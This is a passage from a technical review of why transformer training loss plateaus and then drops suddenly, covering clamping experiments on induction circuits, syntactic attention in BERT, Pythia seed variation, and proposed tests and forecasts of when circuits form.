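$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\big(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\big)^2$$

As in the scalar equations, the plateau comes from a saddle point at zero, and three vectors take longer to leave it than two. Holding **c** at its target throughout training leaves two vectors to learn, with a shorter plateau. Holding both **b** and **c** at their targets leaves

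$$\frac{d\mathbf{a}}{dt} = |\mathbf{b}^*|^2\,|\mathbf{c}^*|^2\,(\mathbf{a}^* - \mathbf{a})$$

and the error then decays exponentially from the first step. Singh and colleagues call this clamping. They took the idea from optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light.

Singh and colleagues first tried to clamp the first layer by fixing its weights to those of a fully trained network. The second layer learned much faster when those weights came from a network with the same random start than from one with a different start. First layers trained from different random starts represent the same information in different directions of the internal vectors, and the second layer has to learn which directions to use. The researchers therefore overwrote activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for each example, and trained everything else by gradient descent.

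For the main experiments, they kept a single second-layer head, the strongest one, and supplied more and more of the circuit.

| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention in one first-layer head | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer computation | Matching and copying in the second layer | A phase change lasting about 75,000 |
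| The whole match operation, including the first layer | Copying the label to the output | Smooth exponential decay |
| Copying | The match operation | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| The first-layer computation and copying | Matching in the second layer | Close to exponential |

The paper calls these units iterations, but its appendices measure training in examples, with a batch size of 32. If the figures also use examples, 200,000 units are about 6,250 training steps.

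### What each clamp changed

Surprisingly, the loss curve kept its shape when the researchers forced one first-layer head to attend entirely to the previous token. Forcing a different head to do this, or several at once, only moved the drop slightly earlier or later. Forcing all eight slowed learning severely, probably because some first-layer heads normally help the second layer copy labels.

This result counts against the simplest version of the acceleration argument, in which any finished component should shorten the wait before the loss drops. The network may learn previous-token attention quickly anyway, or the attention may be of little use until the head also writes the information it retrieves in a form that the next layer can read.

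Singh and colleagues also clamped the whole first layer. They fed the second layer the item from the preceding position, recorded the resulting attention pattern, and then imposed that pattern while the network processed the original input. With this clamp, the phase change became much shorter, whereas the scalar equations predict a shorter plateau rather than a faster drop. Part of the speed-up may come from the clamp, which gives the second layer the information for matching and for copying separately instead of mixed in one vector. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task a bit easier.

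Researchers supplied the whole match operation by fixing the second-layer head's attention on the correct label. The network then had to learn only copying, and the plateau disappeared. When they supplied copying instead, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the network's output scores and ruled out the other three labels. The network then had to learn only which label to attend to, and a short plateau returned. It nearly disappeared when they also supplied the first-layer computation.

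### Three subcircuits

Singh and colleagues concluded that the phase change comes mainly from the interaction of three subcircuits:

- **A:** a first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- **B:** the second-layer head matches its query against what the first layer wrote.
- **C:** the second-layer head copies the label it finds to the output.

Earlier accounts focused on A and B and treated copying as easy. The clamping experiments suggest that copying is a third part that must develop alongside them.

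The evidence is better for B and C than for A. The researchers trained B with A and C supplied, and C with A and B supplied, but they never trained A with B and C supplied. Instead, they inferred A from what changed when they supplied it.

The grouping is also somewhat circular. The researchers were looking for subcircuits that learn without a phase change, and they kept dividing the circuit until the curves looked smooth, so the smooth curves aren't fully independent confirmation. The result for copying is still informative. Copying through an attention head involves multiplying several matrices, yet the loss fell smoothly, so a product of matrices in a transformer doesn't always cause a plateau.

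A separate experiment gives the grouping more support. In the unclamped network, the drop came later when Singh and colleagues used more classes of character or more labels. The clamped runs showed that these two delays had different causes. Adding classes made matching slower to learn but not copying, while adding labels made copying much slower to learn but not matching. This makes sense, since more characters require finer comparisons and more labels require finer copying. When the researchers supplied only A and trained B and C together, both changes affected the curve and the causes couldn't be told apart.

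The main clamping results held for five random initialisations. The results for classes and labels held for most of them, although an ordinary network sometimes learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. Changing the order of the training data made little or no difference. This consistency counts against chance alignment on this task.

### Interaction, or just an easier task?

Fixing a head's attention on the correct label gives the network most of the answer. Training would speed up whether or not the components normally help each other, so faster learning alone is weak evidence for the acceleration argument.

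The pattern across the clamps is stronger evidence that no single difficult component caused the plateau. If one had, the plateau should have remained whenever the network had to learn that component and disappeared whenever the researchers supplied it. Instead, the curves were smooth or nearly smooth when the network learned only matching or only copying. A plateau returned when it had to learn both together, even with the first layer supplied.

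Another comparison suggests that matching and copying each help the other develop. Singh and colleagues took snapshots of an ordinary training run, put perfect matching attention into each one, and used the resulting loss to measure how good copying was by then. This measure of copying improved in a phase change. In the run that had perfect matching from the start, the same loss fell smoothly. If copying simply came first and then made matching possible, supplying matching should have changed little about how copying developed.

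They also ran something close to a control with an irrelevant component. They fixed the attention of one second-layer head at various strengths and left the other seven heads free to learn. When the fixed head attended equally to the correct and the wrong label, it carried no information about the answer, and the usual phase change returned. Interfering with a head is therefore not enough on its own to remove the plateau. With the head fixed to favour the correct label more, the curve became a slow exponential, and with a stronger preference it became a fast one.

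But the plateau also disappeared when the head attended only to the wrong label. The network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. So the clamped head didn't have to resemble an induction head, as long as its attention revealed the answer.

The acceleration argument depends on how the gradient on one component changes as another improves, but none of these experiments measured that gradient. The clamping results are loss curves, which show how fast the network learned. Learning speed is an imperfect substitute for the gradient measurement because the networks were trained with Adam, which partly cancels changes in the gradient's size.

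### Why adding up many heads doesn't explain the drop

In the full network, the induction heads were largely redundant. Removing any one second-layer head after training hardly affected accuracy, except that removing the strongest lowered it by about 1 percentage point. The network reached 98% accuracy with only the strongest head, and also with only the other seven. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each could supply the input for at least one of the strongest induction heads.

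Barez and colleagues interpret this result differently from the paper. They say each head develops gradually and the sharp drop comes from adding the heads together. But the loss also stayed flat and then dropped in the runs with only one working second-layer head, so adding up induction heads can't have caused those drops.

The redundancy also gives researchers a practical reason to intervene during training. If they removed one head at a time from the finished network, they could easily conclude that seven of the eight did nothing, even though having all eight made the network learn faster.

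### Borrowing a layer from a different strategy

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) extended clamping to a harder version of the task, with 12,800 classes and 20 images of each. Every class now had a fixed label, so the network could also memorise labels. It first used an induction circuit to look up the answer in the context. Later it switched to a mixed strategy, using what it had memorised to pick out the right label from those in the context. The first-layer heads changed their attention during this switch, while the second layer stayed nearly the same.

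The researchers then shuffled all the labels, so that only lookup could work. The network got stuck on a long plateau. When they fixed its second layer and output layer to the weights from the end of the earlier run, it learned lookup quickly. This result again matches the main prediction of the clamping experiments, this time on a task where the plateau was a serious obstacle and with second-layer weights from a network that had already stopped using lookup.

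However, that network had used lookup earlier, which might have shaped its second layer. For a stricter test, the researchers took weights from a network trained on data where lookup could never help. Weights saved after about 9.8 to 31.5 million examples still made lookup learnable, but those saved earlier or later did not.

This is a partial control because it shows that not every trained second layer works. But a frozen layer that does the wrong thing can prevent the circuit from forming, so we can't infer from the failures how the network would have learned with an irrelevant but harmless component added.

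The result also fits the evolutionary explanation of how circuits get started. Lookup emerged more easily when the network had another way to solve the task, apparently because the other strategy trained a second layer that lookup could use.

The 2025 paper extends the three-vector model to cover both strategies. Lookup needs **a**, **b** and **c**, the mixed strategy needs **d**, **b** and **c**, and the loss penalizes keeping both **a** and **d**. In simulations, **a** grew first and later faded to zero, as lookup did in the transformer. The fading stopped when the researchers removed a small built-in disadvantage of lookup. They guessed that lookup was at a disadvantage in the real task because the image in the context differed from the image the network had to label. When they made the two images identical, lookup persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer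 one. The model therefore led to a successful prediction, but about which strategy lasts rather than how quickly the loss falls.

### Building the previous-token step into a language model

Olsson and colleagues supplied part of the induction circuit by changing the architecture. In their smeared-key models, each head can mix the key at position *j* with the key from the position before:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

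Each head learns its own α, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, A is at position 5, B is at position 6 and A appears again at position 20. If σ(α) is close to 0, the key at position 6 represents A. A head reading from position 20 can then match position 6 and copy B from it, without relying on an earlier layer.

One-layer models with smeared keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. When models with two or more layers had smeared keys, their in-context learning improved earlier than usual.

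Smeared keys brought the change forward, whereas clamping previous-token attention hardly did, probably because with smeared keys the head no longer needs an earlier head to copy the previous token forward and doesn't have to learn where that information is stored. Smeared keys are therefore closer to the clamp on the whole first layer, which also sped up learning.

Olsson and colleagues designed the experiment to find out whether induction heads cause in-context learning, not why they form suddenly. Removing a step should make the change happen earlier if the acceleration argument is right, but also if the components form one after another or line up by chance. They compared smeared models only with ordinary ones, not with models whose keys were changed in an irrelevant way. They also rate the evidence as weak for large models, where smearing made less difference.

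### Promoting and suppressing syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One may attend from a verb to its object, and another from a noun to its adjective. The researchers measured this syntactic attention by counting how often a word's most attended partner was the word it depends on grammatically.

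In ordinary training, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of the drop. The loss kept falling, and then the model's score improved abruptly on BLiMP, a test of whether it prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The changes remained abrupt when Chen and colleagues used continuous measures instead of accuracy and replaced training steps on the horizontal axis with measures such as the size of the weights, so they were not artifacts of how the results were plotted.

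To test whether syntactic attention mattered, they added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically related words. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. Random guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
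| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, the models never showed the abrupt improvement in grammar. Their conclusion that this kind of attention is necessary for complex grammar seems too strong, because these models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues also write that the models eventually find other ways to represent some of these abilities.

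Promoting syntactic attention is the closest match to supplying a component. It lowered the loss early in training, as expected from the acceleration argument, but led to a much higher final loss. The comparison is imperfect because rewarding syntactic attention adds a second training objective that can conflict with predicting words, whereas a clamp supplies a finished computation.

When syntactic attention was suppressed, a different sudden change in the loss appeared at around 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop. Chen and colleagues attribute it to an alternative strategy that relies less on nearby words. The learning rate was still rising at that point, which may have affected the timing, but the ordinary models had the same schedule and no such early change. A sudden change in loss can therefore occur with or without the expected structure, and someone who saw only the suppressed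 model's loss curve might wrongly conclude that syntactic attention had formed.

When the researchers stopped suppressing syntactic attention after 3,000 steps, it formed earlier and more strongly than usual. The models also had a slightly lower loss, but this advantage disappeared with longer training. The researchers suggest that the models had learned other patterns during suppression that syntactic attention could build on. After long suppression, syntactic attention never rose sharply. The models did worst when suppression ended during the alternative strategy's own transition.

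These results show that internal structures can depend on each other and compete, but they don't isolate mutual reinforcement. The researchers tracked the squared size of the whole gradient, which rose sharply as syntactic attention formed. But any faster fall in loss would usually come with a larger gradient, so the rise doesn't show whether one component increased the gradient on another.

### Induction heads in larger models

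Recent work on language models shows that it is hard to suppress one component without getting a substitute. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), researchers penalised the attention pattern of induction heads during training. Some models still learned to continue random repeated sequences by reading the information from neighbouring positions. When the researchers instead reset the weights of every head that began to act as an induction head, the models formed more induction heads than usual. When they also reset the optimiser's record of past gradients for those heads, the models got stuck relearning them.

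Supplying the whole function has the opposite effect. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in head that copies from earlier text. On repeated sequences of 128 tokens, these models copied better than ordinary models and had 4 induction heads rather than 13 to 15. We would expect this if interchangeable components reduce each other's gradients, but we can't tell from counts in trained models how quickly the remaining heads formed.

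The evidence that best fits the acceleration argument comes from two-layer networks trained on artificial tasks. Singh and colleagues could clamp matching because every example had one correct position to attend to. Ordinary text rarely has a single correct position, and a previous-token head is probably useful there before any induction head exists, so supplying the same components to a language model could shorten the plateau by much less than it did in the small networks.

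## How could the acceleration argument be put to a test it might fail?

A loss curve that is flat and then steep fits the acceleration argument, and so does a smooth one, because averaging can hide a drop. The curve alone therefore can't count against the argument, but measurements of the components can. At least six predictions follow from the argument, or from a simple version of it, and each could be wrong.

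| Prediction | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Components grow exponentially or faster on the plateau | The size of each component in closely spaced snapshots | Growth at a constant pace until the drop |
| Improving component B strengthens the gradient on component A | The gradient on A, with A held fixed, as B gets better | No rise, or an equal rise when an irrelevant part improves |
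| Supplying a relevant component shortens the plateau | The wait with a relevant part supplied, an irrelevant one, and none | No change, or an equal change with the irrelevant part |
| The wait depends on starting size, logarithmically for two components and as a power law for more | The wait at several scales of the initial weights | A wait that barely changes with the scale |
| Waits cluster across random seeds | The wait in many runs with the same settings | A wide, memoryless spread |
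| Components that each help independently cause no plateau | The loss on a linear time axis | A plateau as long as in a matched task that needs the components jointly |

### Growth on the plateau

An exponential curve is hard to tell from other rising curves with only a few snapshots, so plotting A's growth rate against B's size is more informative. In the two-component equations, *a* grows at a rate of *b*(1 − *ab*), which is nearly equal to *b* on the plateau, so the points should lie on a straight line through the origin. If A also has a small gradient of its own, the line starts above zero but still slopes upwards. If A grows at the same rate whatever B's size, the line is flat and the argument fails for that circuit.

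An upward slope is weaker evidence than a flat line. A rising learning rate speeds up both components at once, and a component stored as a product of matrices can speed up by itself. Adam can also hide a rising gradient, so researchers need to record the gradients as well as the weights.

Most public snapshots are too far apart to test the acceleration argument. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked individual abilities, such as continuing a repeated list of numbers, as Pythia models trained. The probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring snapshots, which are 1,000 steps apart, so any acceleration happened between them and was not recorded.

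### Splicing a later component into an earlier model

To find out whether B affects the gradient on A, researchers have to change B and leave A alone. They can do this without further training by copying B from a later snapshot into an earlier one. Let *s* be the early snapshot and *t* the later one. The push on A towards its final form is

$$P_A(t) = -\nabla_A L\big(A_s, B_t, R_s\big)\cdot\frac{A_{\text{end}}-A_s}{\lVert A_{\text{end}}-A_s\rVert}$$

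where *R* stands for the rest of the network and ∇ with subscript *A* is the gradient on A's parameters only. The dot product keeps the part of the gradient that points towards A's final weights.

In the two-component equations, this push is *b*(1 − *ab*). If *a* stays at 0.1 while *b* goes from 0.1 to 1, the push rises from 0.099 to 0.9. If *a* stays at 0.8 instead, the push peaks at 0.31 and then falls to 0.2, because little error remains. When *a* is above one half, the push can fall as B improves even if the argument is correct, so A should come from early on the plateau.

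For the induction circuit, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. Train a two-layer, attention-only transformer on sequences of random tokens with repeated stretches. A previous-token head has no use of its own there, so any effect is easier to interpret than in ordinary text. Save a snapshot every 50 steps, including the optimiser's record of past gradients.
2. In the finished model, find the previous-token heads and induction heads by their attention, and confirm by removing them that the model needs them.
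3. Choose an early snapshot in which the loss on repeated tokens is flat and neither kind of head scores above chance.
4. Copy the previous-token head from each later snapshot into the early one. Each time, compute the push on the induction head's query and key matrices, averaged over a large fixed set of examples.
5. Go back to the unaltered early snapshot and do the reverse. Copy in later versions of the induction head and compute the push on the previous-token head's query and key matrices.
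6. Repeat both measurements with an irrelevant head from the same layer, chosen because its weights changed by a similar amount.

The prefix-matching score a head can reach by chance depends on the context size. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that, to beat chance at the 1% level, a head needs a score of 0.16 with a context of 16 tokens and 0.72 with a context of 4.

If each push rises with the quality of the other component, and much less with that of the irrelevant head, the components reinforce each other as the argument claims. If only the push on the induction head rises, the circuit forms in a one-way sequence, which would be an important negative result. If neither push rises and the splice worked, the acceleration argument is wrong about this circuit.

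### What could go wrong with the splice

Components change during training, so a previous-token head from a later snapshot may write its information in a direction that the early induction head doesn't yet read. The push would then stay small even though the two heads normally help each other. Barez and colleagues describe the same difficulty for probes, which work less well on snapshots other than the one they were trained on. One check is to copy both heads from the same later snapshot into the early model. If the loss on repeated tokens falls close to its later value, the heads still work with the rest of the early network. If it doesn't, they depend on changes elsewhere, and the pushes are hard to interpret.

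A mismatch can also have the opposite effect. If the new head disrupts the spliced network, which never existed during training, the loss and the gradients on many parts may go up. Measuring only the part of the gradient that moves A towards its final form removes some of this effect, and the irrelevant head shows how much is left.

Redundant heads are another problem. If several heads already attend to the previous token, as in the image-labelling network of Singh and colleagues, improving one of them changes little. Researchers should therefore splice in all such heads together or start with a network that has one head per layer.

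Under Adam, a larger gradient need not produce a larger update. If a splice makes a steady gradient ten times as large, and Adam uses common settings, with a decay of 0.999 for its average of squared gradients, the update becomes about five times as large within 20 steps. After 1,000 steps, it is only a quarter larger than it was before the splice. With a decay of 0.95, which Dong used, the update never grows by more than about 11%. A rise in the push therefore confirms the claim about gradients, but not that the circuit forms faster under Adam. To test that, researchers can compute the updates Adam would make or repeat the experiment with plain gradient descent.

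Baherwani and colleagues have already done something similar with outputs instead of gradients. They took the first snapshot in which a Pythia model gave the right answer and the snapshot before it. They ran the earlier snapshot with the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later one, leaving its other weights unchanged. This recovered most of the gain in the probability of the right token. On the repetition task, both the previous-token head and the copying head were necessary.

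The patching experiment shows that the later attention patterns are nearly enough to produce the ability in the earlier model. The effect may be exaggerated, because the researchers chose the heads by how much each one helped on the same example. The experiment also doesn't show what made the patterns form, since patching both heads would restore the ability even if the two heads had developed independently.

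### Relevant and irrelevant help

If the acceleration argument is right, supplying a finished component should make the loss drop sooner. It did in most of the clamping experiments by Singh and colleagues, but forcing one head to attend to the previous token made little difference. A fair test therefore requires researchers to decide beforehand whether the component is only the head's attention pattern or also its output. Otherwise they can explain away any failure by saying they supplied too little.

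Baherwani and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict a row of cells, each of which changed according to its own previous value and those of its two neighbours. The loss plateau was longer for longer rows, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased the attention towards the three relevant cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps for every row length.

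The bias directs the network's attention to the right cells, which is most of what the network has to learn, so the result mainly shows that finding those cells was the hard part. To test the acceleration argument, researchers would also need to bias the attention equally strongly towards three wrong cells and, separately, supply a component that doesn't reveal the answer. Such a component is hard to find, because a good component of a circuit nearly always makes the remaining task easier.

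### Different starting sizes

In the product equations, halving the initial size of every component adds a fixed 0.69 units of time to the wait if there are two components, doubles the wait if there are three, and quadruples it if there are four. Researchers could train the same network with the circuit's initial weights multiplied by 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, and see which pattern the waits follow.

This prediction can fail even if the components accelerate each other. In the labelling model of Muşat and colleagues, the network learns in a finite time even though all three parts of the circuit start at zero, because evenly spread attention already makes each part somewhat useful. Once the starting weights are small enough, shrinking them further no longer lengthens the wait. Finding that the wait doesn't lengthen would therefore rule out a pure product of components, but not mutual reinforcement in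 general.

Researchers would also have to use plain gradient descent, since Adam makes the initial size of the weights matter much less. They should scale only the circuit's weights, because scaling the whole network changes everything it learns. Layer normalisation may partly undo the scaling.

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning (2026)* predicts when learning will occur in 3,200 simulated cases at each of three depths, using each case's starting values, data and target. But the experiment varied these inputs together, so it can't show how much of the timing the starting values explain.

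### Tasks with and without joint components

A matched pair of tasks could test whether plateaus come from needing several components at once. Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1. One network learns their sum and another learns their product, with the same architecture, initial weights and optimiser. Using either input alone reduces the error on the sum but not on the product. If the two plateaus are equally long, needing both inputs at once didn't cause them.

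Both networks may show a plateau, because a network with several layers multiplies weight matrices even when it learns a simple sum. The prediction of no plateau holds only if each component is a single adjustable number or starts out large enough. In a deeper network, a fair test compares the lengths of the two plateaus.

Baherwani and colleagues varied how many input bits each output depended on, and their results don't fit a simple version of the argument. Each output was the parity of a fixed set of input bits, meaning whether an even or odd number of them were 1. With 32 input bits, the network could generally learn the task within 10,000 steps only if each output depended on a single bit or on all 32. One might have expected the task that used all 32 to be the hardest, because those bits are useful only jointly.

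This is probably because attention spread evenly over the input already collects every bit. The attention part is then finished at the start, so the two-component equations predict no long wait. However, a search through possible attention patterns would also be short, because there is only one way to choose all 16 input bits, compared with 560 ways to choose three and 12,870 to choose eight. Tasks that used about half the bits were the hardest, as we would expect from such a search.

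### Waiting times across random seeds

If a circuit grows steadily from the start of training, it should take a similar time to form in every run with the same settings. If it forms only after a rare chance alignment, the probability of it forming at any step should not depend on how long training has already run, and the standard deviation of the waiting times should be about as large as their mean. Published figures include results that match each prediction and results in between.

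| Study | Runs | Standard deviation as a share of the mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* | 5 for each of 10 settings | Median 8%, highest 18% |
| *Marginals Before Conditionals* | 3 per setting | Median 31%, from 22% to 71% |
| Dong, easiest and hardest settings | 60 per setting | 7% to nearly 100% |

The figures in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition (2026)* are for grokking, where the wait also depends on removing the memorised solution. *Marginals Before Conditionals (2026)* attributes its wide spread to the escape from a saddle point, because the time needed to align with a shallow downhill direction varies at random. Each setting had only three runs, so the individual percentages are very uncertain.

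A wide spread of waits across runs doesn't refute the acceleration argument, because differences in starting values can cause it. Suppose all components of a circuit start at the same size, which is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. With two components, the standard deviation of the wait is about 21% of the mean. With three, the wait is roughly one divided by the starting size, and one run in twenty takes more than ten times as long as the median run, compared with about four times in a memoryless process. It is therefore reasonable to predict that waits cluster only when two components are missing, or when a network has so many candidate heads that its best starting point is similar in every run.

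A better test separates the effect of the starting values from that of chance later in training. Barez and colleagues describe forked runs, in which researchers continue training several times from one snapshot, changing a single factor such as the order of the data. Suppose a circuit usually takes 10,000 steps to form, and researchers start 30 continuations from a snapshot at step 5,000. If the components have been growing, the circuit should form after about 5,000 more steps in most continuations. If the circuit is equally likely to form at any step, it should take 10,000 more steps on average, with wide variation. Starting more continuations from step 7,500 would make the difference clearer.

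The test has to include runs that never form the circuit. Dong treated their wait as infinite when calculating medians, and found that leaving these runs out had made some medians 15–19% too low. Runs can also slow down for reasons unrelated to the circuit. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used statistics of the weights to divide training into a sequence of states, and found that some runs entered "detour" states that delayed them.

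### Ten runs of each Pythia model

Researchers rarely have many training runs of the same language model, so van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. Including the originals, there are now ten runs per size, each with different initial weights and a different ordering of the training text.

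A statistical model of the weights divided each run into five states, and most runs passed through these states in the same order. In the 14-million-parameter model, the first change of state came at about step 5,000, with a spread of 700 steps between runs, and the last at 108,000, with a spread of 2,700. Runs of the 410-million-parameter model varied far more. Two of the ten had spikes in the loss and ended with unusually poor scores. Even without those two, the first change came at about step 18,000, with a spread of 22,600.

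These states summarise properties such as the size and variance of all the weights, so a change of state doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit has formed. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to intervene during training to establish any connection. They also warn that the early changes may be too consistent across runs to help, because researchers can't detect a correlation between two events without some variation from run to run.

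Baherwani and colleagues also studied ten runs of Pythia at each of these five sizes, but describe the times at which abilities emerge as random. Some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task, while all the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, at different points in training. This is compatible with the results above, because Baherwani and colleagues tested one example at a time and recorded when the right token became the most likely one. Such a threshold can turn a small difference between runs into a long delay, whereas average scores and statistics of all the weights vary much less.

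The initial weights and the data arrangement changed together, so neither set of results shows which of these two changes caused the variation. Forked runs of these models would show which one did.

### From a drop back to a circuit

Even if all six predictions came true, the inference from a drop to a circuit would need its own test.

In an invented example, training is divided into 100 windows, and a circuit forms in 10 of them. The loss drops suddenly in 8 of those 10 windows and in 9 of the other 90, so in 2 windows a circuit forms without a drop.

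| | Circuit forms | No circuit forms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden drop | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| No sudden drop | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 17 drops (47%) coincide with the formation of a circuit, even though a drop occurs in 80% of the windows where a circuit forms and in only 10% of the others. A drop is still useful evidence, because it raises the probability of a circuit from 10% to 47%. The absence of a drop lowers it to about 2%.

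To get actual numbers, researchers would have to choose the windows and define a sudden drop before looking at the data. One group could then mark the drops while another looked for circuits without seeing the loss curve. The researchers would have to examine windows without drops as carefully as those with drops, which people studying a known phase change have no reason to do.

Unknown circuits would make the result hard to interpret. If 4 of the 9 windows with an apparently unexplained drop actually contained a circuit nobody knew how to look for, the share of drops that mark a circuit would be 71% instead of 47%. Unknown circuits in the 83 windows without a drop wouldn't affect that share, but they would lower the proportion of circuits that form during a drop.

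Researchers can look for new mechanisms without first describing them. One method, discussed by Barez and colleagues, measures the loss along a straight line between the weights of two snapshots. If the loss rises along the way, the snapshots probably use different mechanisms, although a flat path doesn't show that they use the same one. Another method estimates the local learning coefficient of each attention head separately. In a two-layer model, the estimates followed different curves for heads with different roles, and researchers used them to find a previously unknown circuit. The estimates take a lot of computation, and nobody has yet demonstrated the method beyond small models.

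### Naming the circuit in advance

Most of the evidence is retrospective, and Barez and colleagues note that no one has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. When researchers look back, they can choose the circuit, the examples and the stretch of training after seeing which ones fit together.

A prospective test would fix all three before the run:

- the circuit, with a measurement for each component and a threshold for saying that it has formed
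- the subset of the data on which the loss should drop, such as the second occurrence of a repeated phrase
- the window of training in which the drop should come

The predicted window has to be narrow enough for the prediction to fail. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that several known circuits in Pythia models form between about step 1,000 and step 5,000, regardless of model size. Anyone who knows this can often guess correctly that the next circuit will form in that range too, without any theory of why circuits form. The forecast should also specify where no drop is expected, so that false alarms count against it as well as misses.

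### Predicting when induction heads appear

Aoyama and colleagues came closer to a forecast, since their rule needs only the batch size and the context size, which are known before training starts. They fitted it to 35 models, 29 of which they had trained themselves. They estimated when induction heads emerged by approximating the curve of the highest prefix-matching score with three straight lines and taking the point where the first two meet.

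Their predicted and observed numbers of training tokens have a correlation of 0.986, but both are calculated by multiplying the number of steps by the same batch size and context size. A better guide is how well the rule predicts the number of steps in models left out of the fit. They fitted the rule to 28 models and tested it on the other seven, repeating this until every model had been left out once. In most cases the rule explained 80–90% of the variation in the left-out models.

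That is strong evidence for the rule within the range of settings they tried. It is weaker than a successful forecast would be, because they chose the form of the rule after seeing all the models, and the left-out models had settings close to those of the others. All six Pythia models had the same batch and context sizes. When they repeated six of their settings with three seeds each, the emergence points stayed close together, which fits the prediction that waiting times cluster.

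A forecast also needs to specify whether emergence means the start or the midpoint of the rise. Otherwise, it could be off by a factor of more than two and still count as correct. For Pythia, the rule dates the start of the rise to about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens, whereas Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in the same models soon after 2 billion tokens. The Pythia snapshots nearest to the predicted start are at steps 256 and 512.

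The rule doesn't predict whether the heads will form at all. Aoyama and colleagues left out models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer because induction heads never appeared in them. In a separate experiment, they trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred and how often it was then followed by the same token as before. For induction heads to form, the same token had to follow about 37% of the time when 10% of positions were recurrences, and about 89% of the time when 1% were.

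They also found that when more of the training text contained repeated pairs of tokens, the induction score rose more steeply but didn't start rising significantly earlier. If repetition strengthens the gradient on the whole circuit, as in the theory of Musat and colleagues, the score should start rising earlier as well as rise faster. The estimated effect was towards an earlier start, and there were only a few models to compare, so the result is too uncertain to count as a failure of the acceleration argument.

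A rule based on batch and context size can't distinguish mutual reinforcement from steady growth. A forecast based on the components, such as the one Dong made from the timing of previous-token heads, would come closer. Its median error stayed between 4% and 13% when Dong varied the threshold and the method of estimating times between snapshots. Using random heads instead gave an error of 42.5%. Dong fixed the ratio before applying it to new models, which makes the result more convincing than an ordinary retrospective match, though those models had finished training long before.

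### Early warning of new abilities

Such forecasts would be useful in practice because developers would like to know about a dangerous ability before a model has it. Barez and colleagues point out that testing an intermediate snapshot gives only limited assurance about the finished model if an ability can appear after a little more training. Measuring the components might give a warning while the model still fails a test of the ability.

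The amount of warning depends on how the components grow. Suppose each component of a circuit has reached one sixteenth of its final size, and its last doubling took 500 steps. If there are two components growing exponentially, they need four more doublings, or about 2,000 steps. If there are three, each growing in proportion to the product of the other two, they need only about 470 steps. The measurements so far are the same in both cases, so a developer who assumed exponential growth in the second case would expect about four times as much warning as they got. Either forecast also requires knowing the components' final size, probably from an earlier or smaller model.

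Previous-token heads form so soon before induction heads that they give little warning of them. Statistics of the whole network may not give early enough warning either. In the two unusual runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the weights began to deviate long before the scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final scores reliably.

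A smaller model may also be a poor guide to a larger one if researchers train it only once. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that runs differing only in random seed can split into a group that learns a task and a group that doesn't. A single small model that lacks an ability may be an unlucky run, so its failure is weak evidence that a larger model will lack the ability too.

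Some forecasts of new abilities require no knowledge of the underlying circuits. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which researchers fine-tune small models on the task of interest, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They can use the relationship between this shift and the amount of fine-tuning data to predict whether the ability will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The method does require a task that tests for the ability.

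A circuit monitor needs a description of each component it tracks. Most of the available descriptions concern simple abilities such as copying and arithmetic. The abilities developers most want to be warned about may depend on circuits that nobody has described yet.
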